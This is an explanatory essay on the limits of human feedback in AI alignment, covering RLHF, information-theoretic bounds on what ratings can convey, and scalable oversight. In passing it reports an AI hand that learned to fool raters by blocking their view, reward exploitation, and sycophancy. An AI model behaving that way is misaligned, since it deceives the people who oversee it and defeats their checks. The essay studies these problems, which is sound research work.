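# Limited human feedback in AI alignment: where to spend it and how to make each judgement easier

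## How human feedback is used, and why there is too little of it

Human feedback is any judgement that a person gives on an AI system's output or action. Developers use it to train systems and to check them. In training, people record which of two answers is better, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more answers like the preferred ones. To check a system, a reviewer may read a sample of a chatbot's conversations, or a programmer may decide whether an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) can delete a folder. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, argued in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that every stage of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, depends on such judgements. People curate the training data, state preferences, audit systems and monitor them as they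 work.

Checking alone takes a lot of human time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems across 26 domains. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. The paper also reports that two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability of 76%. One system therefore needed about a third more human work than the other, so benchmark accuracy seems to be a poor guide to how much human time a system will need.

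### Training a model on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and then usually to imitate answers that people have written. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a real exchange from a public dataset. A person asks who the president of South Africa is, and one model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. This choice is called a comparison, and the record of it is called a label.

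Developers collect many such labels and train a reward model on them, a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. They often make it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. The model in training, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and a policy that moves too far can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

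The method saves human effort only in that second step, where a limited number of human judgements stands in for the far larger number that training needs. That step also copies any error in the labels into every score that follows.

The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

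Equal scores give a probability of one half. Scores of 3.0 and 0.8 differ by 2.2, which gives a 90% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 10.0 and 7.8 give the same 90%, because only the difference matters. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. The label is the same kind whether a rater picks the better of two good answers or the less bad of two bad ones.

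Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still needs people, or a substitute for them, to make the comparisons.

### How much one judgement can teach

Information theory has a unit for what a label is worth. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For a choice with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

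H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. An even choice has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a two-way choice can have. A 90/10 choice, like the one between the scores 3.0 and 0.8, has about 0.47 bits. Anyone who bets on the favourite will be right nine times out of ten, so on average the answer is not much of a surprise.

Surprise on its own isn't enough, though. Suppose two answers are equally good and the rater picks one by a mental coin toss. The label has a full bit of entropy and teaches nothing about what people want. Mutual information is the quantity that separates noise from news. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here the label and the answer that really is better:

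I(better answer; label) = H(label) − H(label, given the better answer)

If two answers are equally likely to be the better one and a rater picks correctly 90% of the time, the rater's label has 1 bit of entropy. The rater's noise accounts for 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of information about which answer is better. In a harder case, where the rater is right only 60% of the time, the label carries about 0.03 bits of information. It would take at least nineteen of these labels, with independent errors, to carry as much information as one label at 90% accuracy. Budgeting by the number of labels without considering their difficulty can therefore be badly misleading.

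### From practice robots to scalable oversight

Dario Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarizes it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Amodei and colleagues' running example was a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants a room that would still please them after hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every practice run, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which would miss a mess under the rug.

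A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea practical in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without letting them see the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots came close to matching ordinary training on the true score. The Atari results were less consistent. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which there was no ready-made score, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

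In their preprint, Christiano and colleagues report that people judged under 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, they give the figure as about 0.1%, which fits better with their estimate that a reward model reduces the need for human input by roughly three orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work, counted the backflip as "900 bits of feedback", one for each comparison. That is an upper limit, and the method's own assumptions imply a lower figure. Christiano and colleagues modelled their raters as answering at random 10% of the time, so even an obvious comparison would be judged wrongly one time in twenty. At that error rate, leaving ties aside, a two-way answer carries at most 0.71 bits, and 900 answers carry at most about 640.

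People also could not do all of this judging in advance. When the researchers collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agents took that part to strange extremes. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Feedback is hard to collect ahead of time because people need to judge new behaviour as the system changes.

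By 2022 the emphasis of "scalable oversight" had shifted from the number of outputs to their difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now covers both problems, which may need different remedies. Progress on either has mostly been limited to research settings, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

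### What runs short

Human feedback can cost little when the material is short and easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues asked for judgements on clips of a second or two that anyone could compare at a glance. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not far from the $25 they spent on computing, and they concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Longer material is harder to cover. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that a team with a fixed budget must choose between including long conversations and collecting feedback efficiently, and that either way the training is likely to work less well for long conversations. Experts also cost more than contractors, and a training run that stops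 for human answers leaves everything else idle.

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited attention and throughput, verification limited by expertise, biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, and limited counterfactual reasoning. They don't list money as a bottleneck, but more funding would ease some of the five much more than others.

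Limited attention is one reason good human feedback is scarce. Casper and colleagues note that raters get bored and tired, that many are paid per example and so have a reason to hurry, and that some knowledge workers now give such tasks to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of asking a human. People who oversee AI agents have a similar problem. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that one person can follow one agent closely but not hundreds, so the job becomes deciding which agents to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they review by reflex.

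Extra hours can't easily make up for missing expertise. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even though they had unlimited time. More recently, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters, who were paid $15 for a session of about an hour. The raters worked on 3,957 cases of the sort that overseers of AI might face, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. Panels of three, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of them. The researchers deliberately left out material that AI models found easy, so this figure describes how people do on the cases where a human check would be most useful, not on everyday outputs. For work with no clear criteria of success, such as much of alignment research,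 Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that human judgement is systematically flawed, and that a safety assessment could convince its reviewers and still be catastrophically wrong.

Inconsistency in human judgements comes from both random slips and systematic errors. Random slips tend to cancel out when several people judge the same case. Shi and colleagues saw this by accident when leftover data gave one group of panels about seven answers per question and the others about three. The bigger panels looked more skilled simply because more people were voting. But seven judgements spent on one case could instead have covered seven cases. Systematic errors don't cancel out, however many people judge. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some that psychologists have studied for decades: an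 irrelevant third option shifts people's choice between the other two, a number seen beforehand pulls their estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they have found something good enough.

Training makes such errors worse than they would be in an ordinary survey, because the policy moves towards whatever earns approval. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, judged by raters who saw a flat image of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where the raters couldn't tell that it wasn't grasping it.

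Two raters can also disagree because their values differ, without either having made a mistake. The answer the reward model learns then depends on whom the company hired. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that roughly half the raters for one of its early RLHF models were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. A more representative panel would need more people and more labels from each group.

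Approving an agent's plan takes counterfactual reasoning, because the reviewer has to imagine what will happen if the plan goes ahead and what would happen if it didn't. People often do this badly in everyday life, and it is harder still for a long sequence of actions in unfamiliar software. A wrong guess about the option that wasn't chosen may never be discovered, whereas an error missed in a summary can still be found later.

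*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) rejects the argument that the shortage will solve itself as AI systems become better aligned and need less oversight, because this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. It adds that training on the approval of tired or inattentive people could reward the conditions that make their oversight ineffective. Developers are also replacing many human labels with AI feedback, which means labels from a language model. This reduces the number of human labels needed, but someone still has to check the quality of the AI's labels.

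### Which cases, how hard, and in what form

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, expresses the load on supervisors as V × L, where V is the number of items that arrive and L is the work each one requires (sorting, judging and responding). The formula helps to explain why improvements can disappoint. If V doubles every year, a tool that halves L offsets only one year of growth. Better tools may let a hospital with a fixed staff keep up indefinitely if it controls its caseload, but they may not be enough for an organisation that accepts whatever any number of AI systems send it.

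One question is therefore which cases people should judge, and the answer isn't obvious. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to judge the clips on which the models disagreed most, reasonably assuming that the models' predictions were least reliable there. On some tasks, this worked less well than picking clips at random.

The difficulty of each judgement could matter at least as much as the choice of which cases people judge, because a label carries little information, measured in bits, when the rater is nearly guessing. A team might split a hard case into easier parts or give the rater some help. Neither changes which cases reach a person, and a method that picks the most informative cases in theory may well pick the ones that people find most confusing.

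A third question is how to present each case and record people's answers, since this affects how useful the answers are. The 2017 experiments asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than absolute scores. Clip length also mattered. Raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in step with clip length. Raters could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers kept the ties in the database but dropped the pairs that raters couldn't compare, so the reward model never learned which pairs those were.

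## A mathematical limit from the capacity of human judgement

If each human judgement carries only a little information, some goals may be too complicated for people to convey through feedback at all. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025), an independent researcher, tries to make this idea exact by treating the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with a fixed capacity, like a telephone line. Cao derives a floor that an AI system's error can't go below and a ceiling that it shouldn't exceed, both of which depend on that capacity. The floor follows from a standard inequality and holds under its assumptions. The conclusion that more labels can't get past the floor is much less secure, and the ceiling is too high to be very informative.

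### From a wish to a click

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a parent's medical report and then compares two summaries. What they want (U) includes a complete account of the drugs. They skim both summaries, think the second is clearer (H), and don't notice that it leaves out a dose. Then they click on the second (Y). The context (S) is what everyone can see, in this case the report and the request. The AI system has access to Y and S but never to U or H.

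Cao writes this as a chain, U → H → Y given S, and each step can lose information. The person's impression (H) misses part of what they want (U), and their click (Y) conveys very little of that impression.

Each step has its own capacity, measured as mutual information. Cognitive capacity is the most information H can contain about U, over all the ways of judging open to a person with limited time and attention. Articulation capacity is the most information Y can contain about H. The total capacity C is the smaller of the two, which Cao works out for each context and then averages. The smaller one sets the limit because no later step can restore information that an earlier step has lost, a basic result called the data processing inequality. If the inner judgement holds 3 bits about what the person wants and they answer with a two-way click, at most 1 bit gets through. If they write a long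 comment instead, up to 3 bits get through, but the comment can't mention a missing dose that they didn't notice.

C is only an upper limit, because the best way of judging a case may not suit the best way of reporting the judgement. Cao expects the cognitive step to be the usual bottleneck. This seems doubtful for comparisons, at least when the case is easy, because a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit.

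### The floor on error

To derive a lower bound, Cao considers a set of M targets, any of which might be what the person wants. The system's loss measures how bad its mistakes are, from 0 to 1. Each target has an action with a loss of at most ε, and that action has a loss of at least ε + Δ under any other target, so acting on the wrong target adds at least Δ to the loss. Cao also assumes that no action has a low loss for two targets at once. In the simplest case, called 0-1 loss, the right action has a loss of 0 and every other action has a loss of 1, so ε = 0 and Δ = 1.

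One of the M targets then comes up at random, all of them being equally likely. The person gives a signal and the system acts on it. How often must it get the target wrong? Fano's inequality, a result from the early years of information theory, gives an answer. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the idea behind it. The logarithm of M is the uncertainty at the start, and the mutual information I is how much of it the signal removes. Errors can be rare only if the signal removes nearly all of it:

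P(wrong target) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log M

Cao replaces I with its upper limit C and multiplies by the least that a wrong target can cost:

error ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero.

The figures in this example are illustrative, since Cao gives no numerical example. With M = 1,024 targets, as many as ten yes-or-no questions can tell apart, log M is 10 bits and log 2 is 1 bit, using base 2. Under 0-1 loss and with a capacity of 1 bit, the error floor is 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 0.8, so the system acts on the wrong target at least four times out of five. Reducing the error to 0.1 would require a capacity of at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits.

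One of the three implications Cao draws for the design of alignment methods is that the capacity needed for a given error grows in proportion to log M, the target complexity. At an error of 0.1, every doubling of the number of targets requires another 0.9 bits, and about a million targets, which twenty yes-or-no questions could tell apart, require 17 bits. Cao concludes that a system meant to serve people with different values, or several goals at once, needs a channel with proportionally more capacity. Nayebi approaches this difficulty in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* through the resources needed to reach agreement across many objectives.

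Within the model, 0.8 is a cautious figure. Scarlett and Cevher also give a sharper version of Fano's inequality, which raises it to about 0.84. If the signal is a click on one of two answers, simple counting gives a higher figure than either. With only two possible signals, the system can have at most two different responses, so it will miss the target at least 1,022 times out of 1,024.

The model's assumptions matter more than the slack in the inequality, and most of them push the floor up. People often accept a near miss. Scarlett and Cevher show how to allow for this: if each guess counts as correct for up to 32 of the 1,024 targets, the relevant logarithm drops from 10 bits to 5 and the floor falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Some mistakes are also cheap. For rankings, Cao suggests measuring loss as the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but two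 of these may differ in only one pair out of 45, so Δ is 1/45 and the floor at 1 bit is about 0.02. (A set of rankings that differ more could give a higher floor.)

The assumption that no action suits two targets also seems wrong for many conversations, where a careful general answer would satisfy people with different wishes. Cao says that anyone applying the theorem must check this assumption for each task. The theorem also assumes that the choice of target is independent of the context. But a request to translate a letter into French already rules out nearly everything a person might have wanted, so M should count only the possibilities that the request leaves open.

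### More labels about the same target

The formula for the floor doesn't include the number of labels, m. Cao also infers from this that if target complexity and capacity stay the same, extra data alone can't reduce the error below the floor. This would be the paper's most important claim for anyone deciding how to spend a feedback budget.

The floor doesn't fall with m because Cao's model draws a new target for every label, independently of the others. Each label reflects what somebody wanted on one occasion, and no two labels are about the same target. When the system has to act, it therefore has only one signal about the target that matters at that moment. The system may have learned from earlier labels how to read such signals, for example that people tend to click on the longer answer, but those labels contain no information about the present target.

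This might describe a service whose users each click once and never return, but it usually doesn't describe training a reward model. Developers pool thousands of labels because they hope to learn something that stays the same across them, such as people's dislike of invented citations.

Suppose the target stays the same from label to label and the errors in the labels are independent once the target is fixed. Scarlett and Cevher set out the standard result that, in this case, the labels together carry at most the sum of the information they carry separately. So m labels can carry up to mC bits, and mC replaces C in the formula. In the example with 1,024 targets and 1 bit per label, the floor becomes 1 − (m + 1)/10, which drops by 0.1 with every label and reaches zero at the ninth. The same limit holds if a researcher chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

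Nine labels are too few, even though they can bring Cao's floor to zero. Nine two-way answers can form only 512 patterns, so even with perfect answers the system would be right at most half the time. Ten perfect answers to well-chosen questions would be enough, as in the game of Twenty Questions. Real labels are noisier. With raters who are right 90% of the time, the floor doesn't reach zero until the seventeenth label, and at 60% accuracy it takes 310. Collecting more labels still brings the floor to zero, as long as each one adds new information.

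### When every label repeats the same mistake

In the opposite case, a person forms one inner judgement and then answers m questions from it. The chain now runs from U to H and from H to all the labels, so the labels together can't carry more information about U than H does, however many there are. If the cognitive capacity is 3 bits, the floor falls to 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6 and stays there.

| Labels, at up to 1 bit each | Floor if errors are independent | Floor if all labels come from one 3-bit judgement |
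|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 |

These figures, like the earlier ones, apply Cao's formula to cases the paper doesn't work out. Asking more people helps to the extent that they judge independently. Three people with 3 bits each could together supply 9 bits and bring the floor to zero. But if the same feature of the case misleads all three, they are little better than one. For the simulated robot hand, a view from another angle would have helped more than extra raters.

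Most real feedback probably lies somewhere between the two columns, and it is hard to know where, even when judges agree. *JABER* (2026), which describes a quality-control method for labels from people and AI systems, points out that judges may agree because they are right or because they share a bias. AI judges can share habits such as favouring longer answers, especially if they come from the same model family or work from the same prompt. As labels come in, the method continues to consider both explanations and uses both to decide whether more evidence is worth collecting.

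A person's errors can also be correlated over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session push many of their labels in the same direction. Labels from a single session would then provide less information than the same number of independent labels. The paper proposes a way to audit for this problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

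*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found in a simulation that systematic errors in preference data were more damaging overall than random ones. The simulation corrupted part of the data used to train a model that combines several AI judges' scores. With random noise in 30% of the data, the model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. With systematic errors in 50% of the data, where raters consistently scored too high or too low or squeezed their scores into a narrow range, it explained less than 40%. The different levels of contamination exaggerate the contrast between these two figures.

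Sometimes the shared error lies in the instructions. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies the labels a language model gives when its instructions have more than one reasonable reading. For example, if someone asks the model to mark comments as toxic or safe without mentioning sarcasm, "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic on one reading and safe on another. If nobody can tell from the labels which reading the person intended, a system trained on them has a worst-case error of at least half the share of cases where both labels are admissible. If both labels were admissible for 20% of comments, the worst-case error would be at least 10%, however many labels the system was trained on.

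In a test with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, one wording of a prompt produced a floor above zero, while a paraphrase produced no such floor. Rewriting an instruction may therefore help more than buying labels, though the test covers only one model and a few prompts. Anahtarci warns that extending the result to people's interpretations would need separate evidence.

Cao also cites an analysis in which the floor does fall as labels accumulate. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers two possible worlds that differ only on a small share α of cases, where raters lean away from an even split by an amount ε. With n comparisons, the lower bound on the system's shortfall is proportional to

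e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

If α is 5% and ε is 0.1, this halves about every 171 comparisons. Gaikwad adds that a method for flagging the difficult cases would let developers focus their questions on them. By the paper's formula, about 230 comparisons on flagged cases would cut the shortfall to 1% of its starting value.

This argument has a problem, however. In the proof, the data show whether the rater chose the action that is truly better, but a developer knows only which action the rater chose. Suppose raters choose action A 60% of the time on the difficult cases. They lean the right way if A is better and the wrong way if it is worse, but the records look the same in both cases. Extra comparisons therefore can't show which is true, and neither can a flag that marks where raters are biased but not in which direction. A few cases where the right answer is known from some other source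 would help much more. Read this way, Gaikwad's example belongs with the errors that don't average out.

### Close calls and hidden differences

How fast independent labels lower the floor depends partly on how attentive raters are. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derived a floor of the same form as Cao's for a target that stays the same across labels. Xing, who doesn't cite Cao, adds up an upper limit on how much each label can help distinguish one possible target from another. A label given with little attention adds almost nothing to this sum, so a few careful labels can contribute more than many careless ones.

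Xing's model changes the Bradley–Terry formula in one place. The usual version says that the log-odds of choosing an answer equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Xing's version is

log-odds = default tendency + attention × true difference

where the true difference is the one a person would see after considering everything relevant. The default tendency covers habits such as preferring the first answer or a familiar format. Suppose for the moment that there are no such habits. A true difference of 0.2 with full attention (a multiplier of 1) gives a 55% chance of choosing the better answer. So does a difference of 2 with an attention multiplier of 0.1. In Xing's terms, the first comparison is hard because the answers are close, and the second is hard because the difference is hidden. An ordinary reward model treats both as close calls. The mistake matters most in the second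 case, which is where a fluent answer with a serious hidden flaw would fall.

More labels of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same choices. Even if a developer knows how attentive raters are, low attention still increases the number of labels needed. For a true difference of 1, Xing's bound implies that finding the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of it. When attention is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

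Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority of raters choose correctly in every comparison. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but the flaw in C is obvious next to B, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B wins more often in total.

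Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. If a single score per chatbot explained all the votes, the log-odds of each chatbot beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of chatbots. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured as a weighted sum of squares) was inconsistent with any set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008).

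After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates that single scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, a real but small effect. The estimated loss was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention. But the votes combine many people and many kinds of question, which can create the same pattern even if nobody's attention lapses. Xing doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

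### A ceiling too high to be useful

Cao's ceiling comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The theory starts with a prior Q, a probability distribution over possible models that somebody fixes before seeing the data. Training produces a new distribution, P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), measures how far P has moved from Q. With m labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

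error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √((KL(P‖Q) + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

A model that has moved a long way to fit a few labels gets a weak guarantee. Cao's contribution is to limit the divergence by the capacity of human judgement. On average over possible datasets,

KL(P‖Q) ≤ mC + m × I(U; S) + ρ + prior mismatch

The term mC is the most information that m labels can carry about their m targets. I(U; S) is the information the context gives about the target, and ρ is what the model learns from the data that isn't about what people want. The prior mismatch measures how far Q is from the models that training typically produces. C now appears in both the floor and the ceiling, and Cao calls the range between them the Alignment Performance Interval.

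A simple calculation that isn't in the paper shows how little this ceiling rules out. If we keep only the capacity term under the square root, the number of labels cancels and leaves √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This equals 1 when C is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. The loss can never exceed 1, so at or above that capacity the ceiling rules out nothing, and the other terms only raise it. In the example with 1,024 targets, an error of 0.1 required at least 8 bits, and at that capacity the term is about 1.67.

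That calculation is for the average over datasets. To get a guarantee that holds for most datasets, Cao divides the expected divergence by an extra allowance for failure. With an allowance of 10%, the ceiling becomes uninformative at about 0.29 bits, less than a single reasonably accurate comparison can provide. The general PAC-Bayes bound can still be useful if someone measures the divergence for a particular model and finds it small. Substituting human capacity for that measurement makes the bound so weak.

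To form an interval, the two bounds must also apply to the same kind of error. The floor applies to the true loss, which depends on what people want, but a developer can calculate a loss only from labels and contexts. Cao uses the average true loss given each label and context. This is mathematically valid, but computing it requires knowing how probable each target is given a label, and if developers knew that, much of the problem would already be solved. Cao also offers a version with two constants that link the observed loss to the true one, but someone would have to establish them for each task.

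The first solution raises the ceiling further. If the training loss is the average true loss given each label, its average can't be below the floor either. With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 1 bit, the training loss averages at least 0.8 and the capacity term adds 0.59. The ceiling therefore averages at least about 1.39, so it already rules out nothing at 1 bit.

This affects Cao's remaining implication, that models can overfit to the human channel. Cao argues that once a model has learned all the information in the labels about what people want, further training can only fit the labellers' habits. The paper suggests that this may help explain sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where it finds ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

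The explanation is plausible, but Cao's derivation assumes that the training loss is near zero while the floor is high. These can't both hold under the loss that makes the two bounds comparable. They can under an ordinary loss, such as disagreement with the recorded labels, but then the bounds apply to different quantities, as Cao acknowledges. Reports of sycophancy are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because a model could learn to flatter raters even when they were working well within their capacity.

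### A capacity nobody has measured

Cao reports no experiment and no measured value of C in the main text or the twelve appendices. There seems to be no published reply that tests the theorem or supplies a value. Similar theories have the same gap. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives a minimum cost of alignment from the difference between the number of distinctions an AI system can make and the number a person can make, but acknowledges that the result gives no usable figures until someone estimates both numbers for real systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's instructions as a message of a fixed number of bits and argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically long message.

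Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how quickly people process information, but their figures don't give a value for C. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects several of them. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit figure seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Their objection may matter less for feedback on AI systems, because most of that feedback is deliberate.

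A more serious difficulty is that these rates measure something different from C. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. C is an amount per judgement rather than per second, and includes only information about what the person wants. At 10 bits per second, the contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues had time to convey 30 to 50 bits per answer, far more than the 0.71 bits that an answer could carry. Someone choosing between two buttons every four seconds can't convey more than a quarter of a bit per second, however quickly they think. For simple comparisons, the answer format could well limit the information conveyed more than the speed of human thought does.

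Researchers could measure part of this directly. They could give each rater one of sixteen written briefs describing what a user wants, ask the rater to judge answers on that user's behalf, and test how well a program recovers the brief from the judgements. The result would be a lower limit on capacity for that task. Repeating the test with more judgements from each rater, and then with more raters, would show how quickly extra judgements stop adding new information. That would help settle which column of the table is closer to real feedback.

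### Alignment as interface engineering

In the paper's abstract, Cao describes alignment as "interface engineering" and recommends that designers measure the capacity of human judgement, decide which goals to spend it on, and keep the task simple enough for that capacity. Cao also recommends limiting what a model learns from the quirks of its data, and calls for feedback collection methods with an explicit information budget. This advice doesn't depend on the ceiling or on the claim that extra labels are useless.

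Under 0-1 loss and at an error of 0.1, choosing among 16 possible safety rules takes at least 2.6 bits of information, while choosing among 1,024 possible writing styles takes at least 8. A team that collects the same number of labels for both may be collecting more than it needs for one of them. It could also reduce the 1,024 styles to a few groups, or ask users a question before labelling starts, so that the labels need to provide less information.

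How to raise capacity depends on which step is the bottleneck. If the person whose inner judgement holds 3 bits answers with a two-way click, the floor is 0.8. An eight-point scale can carry up to 3 bits, so it could lower the floor to 0.6 with one judgement, but designers would have to test whether real users can use all eight points reliably. No answer format can take the floor below 0.6, because the person has nothing more to report. Going lower would require a better inner judgement, which might come from more time, better evidence, or help in noticing what matters. Similarly, Xing argues that choosing better comparisons to label can't make up for low attention if raters are no more attentive to the new comparisons than to the old ones.

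## How the cost of agreement grows with the number of objectives

Cao's floor concerns one signal about one target. In a paper published at the AAAI-26 conference, Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, derives bounds on the number of bits or messages that people and AI systems must exchange to agree about several objectives at once. These lend some support to the advice to keep the list of objectives short and to concentrate supervision on the cases that matter most, but some of the paper's conclusions go further than its proofs justify.

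### Alignment as a conversation

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives. For a chatbot, these might be helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation, or state, a score from 0 to 1, and D is the number of states. A state could be a prompt together with everything an AI agent has done so far, so D can be enormous.

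Each agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every state, and with some private knowledge that rules certain states out. From these it works out the score it expects. It then sends a message, perhaps just that expected score, and the others use the message to rule out more states and revise their own expectations. In ordinary training, the messages would be comparisons, ratings and safety flags. The conversation succeeds if, for every objective and every pair of agents,

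P(the two expected scores differ by at most ε) > 1 − δ

ε is the largest gap that still counts as agreement, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. The agents can start with different priors. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical priors and 2 for priors with no overlap.

This criterion measures whether the agents agree with each other, not whether they are right, so a person and a model that overlook the same thing will agree immediately.

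### The least that agreement can cost

Nayebi's most general result is that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". The proof uses a simple hard case. For each objective, every agent privately holds a random number from a long list, and the score depends on the sum of all the numbers. Two agents can agree only if one sends the other at least log₂((1 − δ)/4ε) bits. (The published proof has 2ε here, which counts only the values on one side of the estimate.) With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.2, this comes to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

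Suppose three raters and one AI model have to agree about five objectives. The four agents form 6 pairs, so adding up the pairs as the proof does gives 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 bits. Ten objectives would bring the total to 180 bits. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so with five objectives the total would be 420 bits. Doubling the objectives doubles the total, while doubling the agents more than quadruples it, though the factor gets closer to four in larger groups.

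Doubling the number of possible targets adds only one bit to Cao's logarithmic measure of complexity, whereas doubling the number of objectives doubles Nayebi's bound. The two measures are still close, because each added objective multiplies the number of possible targets. Five separate objectives with eight distinguishable levels each make 8⁵ = 32,768 possible targets, or 15 bits on a logarithmic scale, which is the same number of bits as for one pair of agents in the example.

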